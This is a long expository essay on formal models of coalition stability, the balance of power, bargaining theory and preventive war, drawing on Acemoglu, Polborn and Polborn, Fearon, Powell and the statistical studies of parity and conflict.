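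Some of the stronger players were, in effect, right to ignore the theory. In early games, a player with 45 earned $2.81 on average by proposing a pair with the 20 player, and $1.05 by proposing that everyone share. In later games the gap shrank to $2.28 against $1.65, as more of the weak players learned to refuse. A group can't rely on its members' fear of being next if some of them haven't yet thought of it. (States, unlike students, rarely get fifteen tries.)

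### When the larger side can lose

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the larger side always wins. In the model of Polborn and Polborn, where chance helps decide each fight, an attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability

a^m / (a^m + d^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is, meaning how much a small advantage in power or effort raises an actor's chance of winning or its share of the prize. If m is 1, the odds match the shares of power. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the older theory. The winners' power does not change, and the survivors share the prize or fight again.

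Pairs remain unstable. If m is above 1, the stronger member attacks because its chance of winning is greater than its peaceful share. If m is below 1, the weaker member attacks for the same reason. So without costs of war, any fight among three actors eventually leaves only one.

If three equal actors each hold a third of the prize and m is 2, any two of them can beat the third with a probability of 80 per cent. The two winners then fight each other on even terms, so each has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything. Because the actors care only about average gains, they prefer this chance to a safe third. Near-equality therefore gives every pair a reason to attack, whereas under the older theory it kept the three together.

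The actors with 3, 4 and 5 units are not safe either. Suppose that m is 2 and that the actors with 4 and 5 units attack the one with 3. They win with a probability of 90 per cent, and 4 then has a 39 per cent chance of beating 5, so its chance of winning both fights is 35 per cent. That is slightly more than the third of the units it holds in peace, so it agrees to the attack. If m is 4, its chance falls to 29 per cent, and it refuses. No other pair can agree on an attack.

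But an actor can also attack alone. Suppose m is still 4 and the actor with 4 attacks the actor with 5. The actor with 3 has a 19 per cent chance of ending up with everything if it joins the attacker, and a 15 per cent chance if it waits to face the winner. It would much prefer the 25 per cent it had in peace, but the attack has ruled that out, so it joins. The attacker then has about a 60 per cent chance of ending up with everything.

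Polborn and Polborn prove that this happens with any three unequal actors if none has half of the total and fighting is decisive enough. I think this damages the older result more than the element of chance does, because it applies exactly when the larger side nearly always wins. The three actors in Acemoglu and colleagues' model stay at peace partly because its rules require a majority to agree before anyone can be attacked.

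Few distributions of power are safe from both kinds of attack, and they exist only at intermediate values of m. There are almost none when m is above about 20. In most of the safe distributions, the two weaker actors together are only slightly stronger than the strongest, so power is far from equal among the three.

Making war destructive doesn't always preserve peace. Polborn and Polborn take shares of 10, 40 and 50 per cent with m at 2.2, a distribution that is peaceful when war destroys nothing. They then let each battle destroy part of the prize, and more of it when the sides are evenly matched. The strongest actor now attacks the weakest. The middle one can safely stand aside, and does, because a war between the two survivors would destroy too much for either to start it. As with the binding party and the stricter voting rule, peace between two actors harms a third.

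The two theories also differ about how a group shrinks. In Acemoglu and colleagues' game, the group reaches its final membership in a single round, since nobody joins a purge knowing they will be purged next. The Soviet leadership shrank in stages after Lenin's death in 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky, then lost their own places to Stalin and his new allies, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Stalin expelled those three from the politburo in 1929 and 1930. In Polborn and Polborn's model, a sequence like this can occur when members take reasonable gambles. But the allies may instead have misjudged Stalin, whom few observers in 1924 would have picked as the strongest, and we can't tell from the sequence of events which explanation is right.

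### Building up power

In the models so far, actors fight with the power they started with. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) lets them build more. In each period, players inherit power, lose some of it, and can add more. Adding power lowers a player's payoff, and the reduction grows steeply with the speed at which they add it. One player then wins that period's resources. A player with power x wins with a probability proportional to e^(λx), so differences in power matter more when λ is larger. Losers stay in the game, so the model is about whether a distribution of power persists, not whether the players survive.

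A little extra power raises a player's chance of winning, p, at the rate λp(1 − p). This rate is greatest when p is one half and small for a player who is far behind. Players who start close together therefore keep pace until all reach the maximum. If one starts well ahead, the others find it less and less worthwhile to compete and let their power decline. Papazyan proves that only three kinds of distribution can be stable: all players hold the same power, several hold the maximum and the rest nothing, or one player holds all the power. The players' starting power determines which of these distributions they reach.

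Equality is harder to sustain among more players. Among N equal players, p is 1/N, so the gain from extra power is λ(N − 1)/N², which shrinks as N grows. In one of Papazyan's illustrations, λ is 2.5 and the marginal cost of staying at the maximum is 0.2. The gain is 0.207 with eleven equal players and 0.191 with twelve, so equality at the maximum is stable with eleven players but not with twelve. Papazyan's main result is that in sufficiently large societies, unchecked competition leaves power with a few. But the players in this model look only one period ahead. If they are patient enough, the only stable outcome is for everyone to hold the maximum.

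### When victors keep what the losers had

In Jordan's pillage games, resources are themselves power, so a robber becomes both richer and stronger. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* identifies the distributions that no coalition can overturn. When wealth is the only source of power, any actor who holds some must be at least as strong as all the others combined, or the others would rob it. Three or more holders can't all meet that condition, so the only safe distributions give everything to one actor or half each to two.

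If actors also have personal strength that nobody can steal, and that strength is large enough relative to the wealth at stake, no single distribution is safe. An actor left with no wealth still has the strength to join the next coalition. With three actors, the only stable set in this case consists of the three distributions that give half the wealth to each of two actors and nothing to the third. If the actors' strengths are too unequal, even this set doesn't exist.

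Whether capture changes Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusions depends on how the victors divide what they take. If they divide it in proportion to their power, their relative power stays the same. For example, if agents with power 4 and 5 eliminate one with power 3, they end up with 5.33 and 6.67. The weaker is then as exposed to the stronger as before, so it should still refuse to join the coalition.

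If the actors with 4 and 5 can choose how to divide the three captured units, the actor with 4 can take two and the actor with 5 can take one. Both then have 6 and neither can remove the other, so the pair is stable after all. The actor with 3 can no longer count on its enemies' distrust of each other. As in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, it has to give up some of its units to stay safe, here by giving one to the actor with 5.

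In the group with 3, 4, 5 and 6, the strongest actor is also removed only if power can't be transferred. If it can, the actor with 6 gives four units to the actor with 5, who then has 9, half of the total, and the giver survives with 2. A group of four therefore doesn't have to shrink to three, so the sequence of 1, 3, 7 and 15 isn't a general law about coalitions.

Models between these extremes give less clear-cut results. In Jandoc and Juarez (2017), winners gain power according to their share of the resource, and losers can join later coalitions. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, in which power also depends on resources, finds that self-enforcement can fail unless one restricts the distribution of power or the coalitions that may form.

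Whether the victor captures the loser's power matters most to an actor that stands aside. If an actor with 5 units of power defeats one with 3 while a third, with 4, waits, the third then faces an opponent with 5 units if the loser's power disappears, but 8 if the victor takes it. Polborn and Polborn leave capture to later work, along with the opposite case, in which casualties weaken the winner for the next fight.

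## Is war less likely when two rivals are equal?

The outcome considered here is peace between two states, not the survival of either or the persistence of a distribution of power. When only two rivals face each other, no third actor can rescue the weaker one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' game, a pair is stable only if the two sides are exactly equal, which seems to favor parity. It is much less clear that equality prevents war in theories that account for the harm real wars do to both sides and the uncertainty of their results.

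Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) divides earlier writers into two schools. The balance-of-power school expects war to be least likely when power is evenly divided, and the preponderance-of-power school when one side is much stronger.

The balance-of-power school argues mainly that a state that might well lose a war is careful about what it demands. Arnold Wolfers thought that a balance restraining every nation was safer in the long run than hegemony, even by nations with a peaceful reputation. Many writers in this school have several states in mind, because an even distribution of power among them allows more coalitions against an aggressor, but some apply the argument to two. Quincy Wright expected great instability between two states unless they were nearly equal in power, or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. Mearsheimer holds that both bipolar and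 multipolar systems are more peaceful when the leading powers are more equal.

A. F. K. Organski, who founded power-transition theory, argued that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that "the weaker side would be plainly foolish to attempt battle for what it wants". The historian Geoffrey Blainey also thought that unequal power made war less likely, but for a different reason. He thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and a large, obvious advantage leaves them less to disagree about.

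Both schools describe effects of the same change. If one state grows stronger, its rival is more likely to give in to any particular demand, as Organski expected. But the stronger state knows this and demands more, as Wolfers feared, and the rival may resist the larger demand. Powell points out that the net effect on the risk of war is unclear without knowing how large the demands will be.

### A bargain that both sides prefer to war

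Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give the winner the whole $100. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each. Both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon (1995), who gives this example in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks the main puzzle about war is why states don't agree on one of these divisions instead of fighting.

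If the first state instead has an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to its rival, so both prefer to war any division that gives the first state more than $60 and less than $100. The range has moved, but it is still $40 wide, because its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if state A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer to war any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B.

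So power determines the terms of a reasonable settlement before it has any effect on the risk of war. A weak state should expect a bad deal, but accepting one is better than fighting a war and getting the same result. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe this bargaining theory as the field's new standard view, established in widely used textbooks. In their summary, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

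The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. A throne is hard to divide, but Fearon thinks states can usually add money or another issue to the deal. He finds two better explanations for why bargaining fails. One is a commitment problem, in which a state will later have the power and the incentive to break the deal. This matters most when relative power is changing. The other is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to misrepresent them, which can happen even if relative power never changes.

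Blainey argued that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength. Suppose two states dispute $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 from war, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. But rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so Fearon asks why they don't share what they know before fighting.

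Russia and Japan disagreed about whether they were equal when they went to war in 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much their relatively untested army had improved. Russia, confident of its strength, refused repeated Japanese offers of a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan might have changed Russian minds by revealing its strengths and plans, but this would also have helped Russia prepare. Russia might also have doubted the claims, since a weaker Japan would have had good reason to make them too.

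States that agree about their strength can also fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have sent the same warning if it had been bluffing, so the warning did little to change German beliefs.

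### The gap between power and benefits

Powell builds this second kind of uncertainty into a model. Two states, S1 and S2, share a territory, and S1 now holds a fraction q of it. If they fight, S1 wins the whole territory with probability p; otherwise S2 wins it. Both know p, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting, which can also stand for its reluctance to fight. One state proposes a new division. The other can accept it, attack, or refuse and make a counteroffer, and the offers alternate until there is a deal or a war.

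S1 is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share, that is, if p − c1 > q, where c1 is its cost of fighting. S2 is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c2 > 1 − q. They can't both be dissatisfied, because adding the two conditions gives 1 − c1 − c2 > 1, which is impossible if fighting has a cost. If both are satisfied, neither can make a believable threat and the shares stay the same.

If S1 might be dissatisfied, the two states never exchange offers for long. S2 will not offer more than it would take to satisfy the most warlike opponent it thinks it might be facing. Such an opponent gains nothing by holding out, and while it waits it has to live with a division it likes less than war, so it accepts or attacks at once. If S1 refuses without attacking, S2 concludes that S1 isn't willing to fight and concedes nothing. An S1 that isn't willing to fight should therefore accept any improvement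 it is offered, so the outcome depends on how generous S2's first offer is.

To calculate the risk in a simple version, suppose that both states care only about their average gains, p is greater than q, and S2's cost is c2. S2 thinks S1's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, where C is larger than c2. S2 offers S1 a share x.

1. S1 attacks if p − c1 > x, or in other words if c1 is less than p − x. Call p − x the shortfall, s. The chance of an attack is then s/C.
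2. If S1 accepts, S2 keeps 1 − x, which equals 1 − p + s. If S1 attacks, war is worth 1 − p − c2 to S2. Weighting these by their probabilities gives S2 an average of (1 − p) + s(C − c2 − s)/C.
3. The product s(C − c2 − s) is zero when s is 0 and when s is C − c2, and is largest halfway between them. S2's best shortfall is therefore (C − c2)/2, which makes the chance of war (C − c2)/(2C).
4. S2 gains nothing by offering S1 less than it already has, so the shortfall can't be more than p − q. If p − q is smaller than the best shortfall, S2 leaves the division as it is, and the chance of war is (p − q)/C.

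The risk of war is therefore the smaller of (p − q)/C and (C − c2)/(2C). With C at 0.4 and c2 at 0.1, it looks like this:

| S1's chance of winning (p) | S1's present share (q) | Share S2 offers | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% |

In this example, equal rivals can face no risk of war or the highest risk possible, and so can very unequal ones. The risk depends on how far S1's share of the benefits falls short of its power.

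The last row is a problem for Organski. S2 has only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, and it could guarantee peace by offering S1 a share of 0.9 and keeping 0.1. If it offers 0.75 instead, it has a 62.5 per cent chance of keeping 0.25 and a 37.5 per cent chance of a war that is worth nothing to it. That gives it about 0.16 on average, which is more than the 0.1 it would keep by guaranteeing peace. A weak state can therefore rationally risk a war it would very likely lose, in the hope that the stronger state will accept a smaller share rather than fight.

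Once the gap between power and benefits passes 0.15, the risk of war levels off, and extra power only gets S1 better terms. For example, if q is 0.5 and S1's chance of winning rises from 0.8 to 0.9, S2 raises its offer from 0.65 to 0.75, and the risk stays at 37.5 per cent.

In his own example, Powell lets both states' costs lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and calculates the risk of war for an observer who knows neither. If g is the gap between p and q in either direction, the risk is g − g² until g reaches one half, and one quarter after that. These figures depend on his assumptions about costs, but when power matches benefits, the risk is zero whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes gambling. If even the most warlike S1 has some minimum cost of fighting, small gaps also carry no risk. With a minimum of 0.1, the risk in the two rows now at 25 per cent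 would fall to zero.

The balance-of-power school is right if the two states already divide the benefits evenly. No division makes the preponderance school right, because it expects peace whenever either state is far ahead. For example, a division that gives S1 nine tenths of the benefits is safe if S1 is dominant, but about as dangerous as possible if S2 is.

### Why other models give other answers

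Fearon analyses a situation in which one state takes what it wants and the other must acquiesce or fight. Suppose S1 does this, its cost of fighting is 0.1, and it knows only that S2's cost is between 0 and 0.4. By the same calculation as before, S1's best choice is to take a share 0.15 larger than its chance of winning, p. It takes 0.65 if p is 0.5 and 0.95 if p is 0.8, and in both cases the risk of war is 37.5 per cent. (If p is above 0.85, there isn't enough territory for S1 to take this much.) The old division of territory doesn't matter, because S1 doesn't need S2's agreement to change it.

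According to Powell, Fearon concluded in 1992 that the distribution of power has no effect on the likelihood of war when a state can seize territory without a war. Powell's own model rules out such seizures. Which analysis applies to a real dispute presumably depends on whether a state can occupy the territory before its owner can respond.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman got a third answer in 1992. In a version of their model where domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance, they found that war is least likely when power is uneven, and that dissatisfaction with the status quo is unrelated to the likelihood of war. This makes sense, because a stronger state that can't raise its demands removes the effect that worried Wolfers and leaves only the one that reassured Organski.

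Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, found scholars arguing that war is least likely when power is equal, that it is least likely when power is unequal, and that the distribution of power makes no difference. He argues that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises, so which one is right depends on which premises fit the situation.

He thinks two things matter most. The first is whether a compromise would itself change the balance of power. If S2 gives up a province with its fortresses and taxpayers, it is less able to refuse the next demand, and S1 may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't make one. The second is how many states have an interest in the outcome. Powell's model leaves out both, because it has only two states and gaining territory doesn't make either one stronger. Powell's result is therefore most convincing for disputes over things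 that add little to military power, and less so for strategic territory.

His states also agree about who would probably win, unlike Russia and Japan in 1904. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that when the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Even if a world government enforced any treaty the sides chose to sign, a state's best bargaining strategy might still include a calculated risk of war. Anarchy adds to the danger because a side may later take advantage of a treaty that nobody enforces.

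In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari drop the assumption that power stays fixed. In their model, a war redistributes power but the loser survives, and players consider how war will affect their future position. The main driver of war is still a mismatch, here between military and political power. This resembles Powell's gap between power and benefits, so his central idea seems to hold under at least one major change in assumptions.

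### What statistical studies have found

David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an early test in 1972, covering the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They measured how concentrated military and economic capabilities were among these powers every five years, and compared this with how much war followed. Their index starts from each power's share of the group's capabilities, s_i. With N powers, concentration is

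√[(Σs_i² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)].

"Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965" (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) measures how concentrated capabilities are among the major powers, using an index that is 0 if all the shares are equal and 1 if one power has everything. In its data, a more even distribution went with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth. But the paper uses five-year intervals, which give it only about 29 observations across both centuries, and the two world wars strongly affect the twentieth-century result.

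Edward Mansfield, using the same kind of measure in the early 1990s, found instead that war was least likely when capabilities were either very evenly spread or very concentrated, and most likely in between. His result partly supports both the school that expects equality to prevent war and the school that expects concentrated power to prevent it.

Neither result is much evidence about pairs of rivals, because the index can be the same whether or not the two strongest powers are equal. Suppose four powers have 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent of the group's capabilities. The index is about 0.35. It is also about 0.35 if one power has 51 per cent, more than the other three combined, and the others have a little over 16 per cent each.

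Other researchers who studied particular disputes and wars also disagreed. Powell reports that Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss, using conflicts from 1815 to 1965, found parity more peaceful. William Moul found parity less peaceful for serious disputes among the European great powers from 1815 to 1939, and so did Woosang Kim for great-power wars, including those between 1648 and 1815. Zeev Maoz, using disputes from 1815 to 1976, found no significant relation, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman.

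Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers asked different questions. Siverson and Tennefoss, like Moul, studied escalation, meaning whether a conflict that has already begun becomes more serious. If 100 pairs of equal states had 20 disputes and 4 wars, and 100 pairs of unequal states had 5 disputes and 2 wars, the equal pairs would fight twice as many wars, but only a fifth of their disputes would end in war, compared with two fifths for the unequal pairs. Parity would therefore look more dangerous than inequality to a researcher who counted wars per pair, but safer to one who counted wars per dispute.

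Another explanation, from Powell, is that these studies generally did not account for the existing division of benefits. The table shows how the same causes of war could make parity look dangerous in one century and preponderance look dangerous in the next. Suppose that in the first century most equal rivals are in the position of the third row, where p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, and most unequal rivals are in the second, where both are 0.9. Parity will look dangerous, with a 25 per cent risk of war against zero for preponderance. If in the next century the equal rivals are in the first row and the unequal ones in the last, preponderance will look dangerous, with a 37.5 per cent risk against zero for parity.

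This could explain why Singer and his colleagues' result reversed, but nobody has established that it does, because it is hard to measure q, or more precisely how much a government values what it already has. Powell admits that his theory doesn't supply a way to do it. He criticises Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's measure because, for risk-neutral states, it amounts to assuming an even division in every case. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to look back at any war and decide that there must have been a gap between power and benefits.

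Private information also complicates statistical work. If governments go to war because they misjudge something hidden from them, researchers usually cannot see it either. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Particular wars are therefore hard to predict accurately, but a pattern should still be visible with enough cases, because the chance of war in Powell's model varies from zero to more than a third.

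### Neighbours, distance and the measurement of power

Even when researchers find that equal states have more disputes, parity may not be the reason. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, notes that new states tend to appear in geographic clusters. The five small republics that emerged from the breakup of the Central American federation around 1840 are an example. They became independent in similar conditions, so they were more alike in power than two states chosen at random. They were also neighbours, which gave them borders to dispute.

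Gibler finds that states' capabilities change little over time, so pairs that start out roughly equal mostly stay that way. He then adds several measures of the conditions under which states entered the international system, and any one of them is enough to remove the statistical relation between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also finds no relation between parity and war in the same period.

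This is strong evidence against treating the raw correlation as an effect of parity, but weaker evidence that parity has no effect at all. If the conditions under which states came into existence largely determine which states are equal, those conditions and parity will be closely correlated, and it is hard for any statistical method to separate their effects. Still, a correlation that disappears whenever researchers account for those conditions gives little support to either school.

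The two sides in most wars are unequal, a point Gibler credits to Marc Hutchison. This doesn't show whether equal rivals are less likely to fight, because most pairs of states are unequal as well. If only 5 pairs in 100 are roughly equal, and each of these is three times as likely to go to war as an unequal pair, unequal pairs will still account for 95 of every 110 wars.

Most of these studies also depend on some measure of national power, usually the Composite Index of National Capability. This index averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. If one state has four times as many people and soldiers as its rival, and the rival has four times as much industry and military spending, they may score about the same, although a war between them might be very one-sided. In 1894, China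 scored far above Japan, largely because of its population, but Japan won the war between them within a year.

Powell's p is a probability of victory, and a ratio of capabilities is a poor substitute for it. In the contest formula, a side with 55 units of capability against its rival's 45 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if the decisiveness exponent m is 1, but about an 88 per cent chance if m is 10. A data set would record near-parity in both cases, but the two governments would expect a nearly even fight only in the first.

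Distance makes the comparison harder still. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a state's strength declines the further from home it has to fight, which he called the loss-of-strength gradient. If a state with 100 units of strength loses half of them on the way to fight a state with 50, the two meet as equals. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues in its subtitle that forgetting this gradient misses the real power relationship, and reports that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to militarized disputes. In 1904, Russia was a much larger power than Japan by national totals, but it had to supply its army in Manchuria by a single-track railway across Siberia. A comparison that allowed for distance would be closer to the Japanese chief of staff's estimate of fifty-fifty.

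## What happens to a balance when power is shifting?

Two rivals can keep the peace by dividing what they dispute in line with their power, but once one of them grows stronger, the division no longer matches. They could agree on new terms each time power shifts, but the declining state can foresee that those terms will be worse for it, and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call a war begun for this reason a preventive war. Such a war is a danger even if neither state wants to destroy the other.

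### A promise nobody can rely on

States A and B share a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and they value both days equally. A has a 0.3 probability of winning a war today and a 0.8 probability of winning one tomorrow. Each state loses 0.05 if they fight, and whoever wins a war today takes both prizes.

1. If B attacks today, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 1.35, and A expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55.
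2. If B waits, the most that A can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. Tomorrow A could get 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves B with at most 0.25.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.25 to B, and B attacks.

Both states would do better if A conceded everything today and settled for 0.6 tomorrow. B would get 1.4 in total and A 0.6. A would gladly sign this deal today, but tomorrow it could get 0.75 by fighting, and under anarchy nobody can hold it to 0.6. Because of this commitment problem, B attacks even though neither state has misjudged anything and A is willing to give up everything it has today.

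In general, let A's chance of victory rise from p1 to p2, and let the costs of war be c_A and c_B. War today gives B 2(1 − p1) − c_B, and waiting gives it at most 1 + 1 − (p2 − c_A). B attacks if

p2 − 2p1 > c_A + c_B.

If A's chance rises to 0.8 (p2 = 0.8), the left side is 0.2, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.1, so there is war. If it rises only to 0.65, the left side is 0.05, and A can offer B enough to avoid war.

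That last result depends on which state gains from keeping the peace in the future. The formula gives B everything beyond what A could get by fighting. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) instead lets the rising state make take-it-or-leave-it offers, so B gets only what B could get by fighting. If neither state discounts the future, the condition for war becomes p2 > 2p1, and a rise to 0.65 is enough to cause war.

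| A's chance tomorrow | B attacks today | B waits and gains most from peace tomorrow | B waits and A gains most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

### How fast is too fast?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Let M_A(t) be what A can secure for itself by fighting at time t, and V the value of everything the two states have to divide from then on. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. War follows if

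δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is how much A's fighting position improves over one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the amount left over after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example with p2 at 0.8, the left side is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2 and the right side is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1.

If the rivalry goes on indefinitely, much smaller shifts can lead to war. When war destroys a tenth of all future benefits and both states are very patient, a one-time rise of just over 11 percentage points in A's chance of victory is enough. This is because the most A can offer today is today's prize, which was half of all there was to divide in the two-period game but is a small part of the total in a long rivalry.

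Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first brings a military advantage. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the rival even if neither state has built anything. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, very patient states can't settle once a state's chance of victory is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first.

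His condition covers one period at a time, but Colin Krainin showed in 2017 that slow shifts can add up to cause war. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the benefits and A's chance of victory rises by 5 points a year, from 0.3 to 0.8. No single year's rise is nearly enough for war, but A can't credibly promise to accept, ten years from now, less than it could then get by fighting. If δ is 0.98, that future chance of 0.8 counts as about 0.65 today, which is 0.35 above A's present chance. This exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so B fights. If δ is 0.9, the largest such gain over any number of years is about 0.03, and B has no reason to attack.

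So a slow shift in power is safer only if it takes longer than governments look ahead. A government that looks far ahead also has to trust its forecast. Many Americans in the 1980s expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs, but it never did, so a war to prevent this would have been unnecessary.

Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If both are right, most of Taylor's wars must have come from slower growth of the kind Krainin studies, or from changes in armies and alliances, which can happen much faster than economic ones. Advanced AI might make large and rapid economic shifts less rare.

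### Does danger peak when a challenger catches up?

In his power-transition theory, Organski expects the most danger around the time a challenger catches up with the dominant state. He thinks industrialization lets challengers grow, and that the danger comes from challengers dissatisfied with the international order the dominant state leads. A satisfied challenger can overtake the dominant state peacefully.

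Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national product as their main measure of power. Among the strongest contenders, they found major wars only where one state was overtaking another, and in about half of those cases. The result fits the theory but rests on a handful of wars, including both world wars. Woosang Kim found that parity was dangerous among great powers before 1815, which gives the theory some support from a period before industrialization, although Organski had attributed shifts in power mainly to industrialization.

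The standard counterexample is the United States, which overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. Power-transition theorists reply that the United States was broadly satisfied with the British-led order. That may be true, but if researchers measure satisfaction only after they know the outcome, the theory can explain any result.

It is also hard to explain why a challenger that is still growing would start a war at parity, since it gets better terms every year it waits. The declining state has the stronger motive to fight, and it should act much earlier. In the two-period example, B attacks when A's chance of victory is only 0.3. The commitment problem therefore predicts the most danger when a large part of the shift is still to come, which may be long before the two states are equal.

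The First World War fits either account, depending on whether one compares Germany with Britain or with Russia. Germany had caught up with Britain in industry, as Organski would expect of a challenger. But German generals also feared falling behind Russia, whose army was growing under a programme due to finish around 1917, and some of them wanted a war before then.

### Coalitions against a growing state

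The presence of a third state changes both the danger and the possible responses. In 1987, Niou and Ordeshook extended their theory of shifting coalitions to two periods, with states that grow and can invest. In their model, either a single state or a coalition may start a preventive war, but states also have responses other than war.

The states with 45, 30 and 25 units show why. If A grows by a third while B and C don't grow, A will have 60 of 115 units, more than half, and can eliminate both. B and C can still stop A together today, so to survive they have to act before it grows.

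B and C could fight A now, though C would want to weaken A without eliminating it, because B would be stronger than C if A disappeared. They could also invest enough to add 5 units between them. Alternatively, A could give them 2.2 of its units today. A would then grow to about 57.1 while B and C together held 57.2, just enough to stop it. A has good reason to offer this, since the alternative is to face a stronger coalition now.

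Investment has its own danger, because a state that arms to keep up has to go on paying. Powell shows that this expense alone can push two very patient states into war, without any shift in power. If attacking brings no military advantage, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller fraction of their resources than they spend on deterring each other. For example, if they spend 15 per cent of their joint resources on arms every year and war would destroy 10 per cent, one of them does better by trying to eliminate the other. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. The United States paid that cost for almost forty years without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship.

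### When the prize is itself a source of power

A settlement can also shift power, as Wagner warned, if B gives up a province that strengthens A. One might therefore expect B to fight over the first province.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. In each round, one state takes what it wants, and the other accepts or fights. Fearon proves that they never fight if neither likes gambling, if they can divide territory as finely as they want, and if a little more territory makes a state only a little stronger. Under these conditions, the first state takes as much as it can without making war worthwhile for the other.

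This peace can be very bad for the victim. Suppose each state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory, δ is 0.9, and a war would do the victim as much harm as losing one round's yield from the whole territory. The aggressor then takes 1 per cent of the territory in every round, and a victim that started with half disappears after fifty rounds without a war. If territory had no effect on power, the aggressor would take 10 per cent once and stop. Fear of later demands makes the victim concede only a tenth as much at a time, but it doesn't prevent the victim's elimination.

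Both states can survive if extra territory adds little to military strength. With δ still at 0.9, if an extra percentage point of territory adds only half a percentage point to a state's chance of victory, the two states move from almost any starting point towards a stable division, closing about 9 per cent of the remaining distance each round. If it adds two percentage points instead, any departure from that division grows by about 5 per cent a round, until one state has lost all or almost all of its territory.

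War becomes possible when a small piece of land brings a large jump in power, as a mountain pass or the Golan Heights might. B could give up land on the far side of the pass, but once it gives up the pass, A can demand everything else. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause war if the states are patient enough and one of them would rather fight than keep the present division. Powell points out that this is because what war destroys becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fifth of the whole stream, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to cause war, and few rivers or ridges would shift power that much.

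Territory that comes only in fixed pieces causes similar trouble, because states can't make small concessions. Fearon finds that if patient states are equally good at turning resources into military power, they stay at peace and keep their borders when they are roughly equal or extremely unequal, but fight when the imbalance is moderate. Mansfield similarly found that war was most likely at intermediate concentrations of power, but measured concentration among all the major powers, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

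### Negotiating over power itself

If B fears A's growth, A could offer to grow less. In the two-period example, A would need to hold its future chance of victory to 0.7 instead of 0.8. It would then get 0.65 tomorrow, better than the 0.55 it expects from a war today, and B would do as well as it would by fighting. B wouldn't have to trust A's word, because A would be too weak to profit from breaking it.

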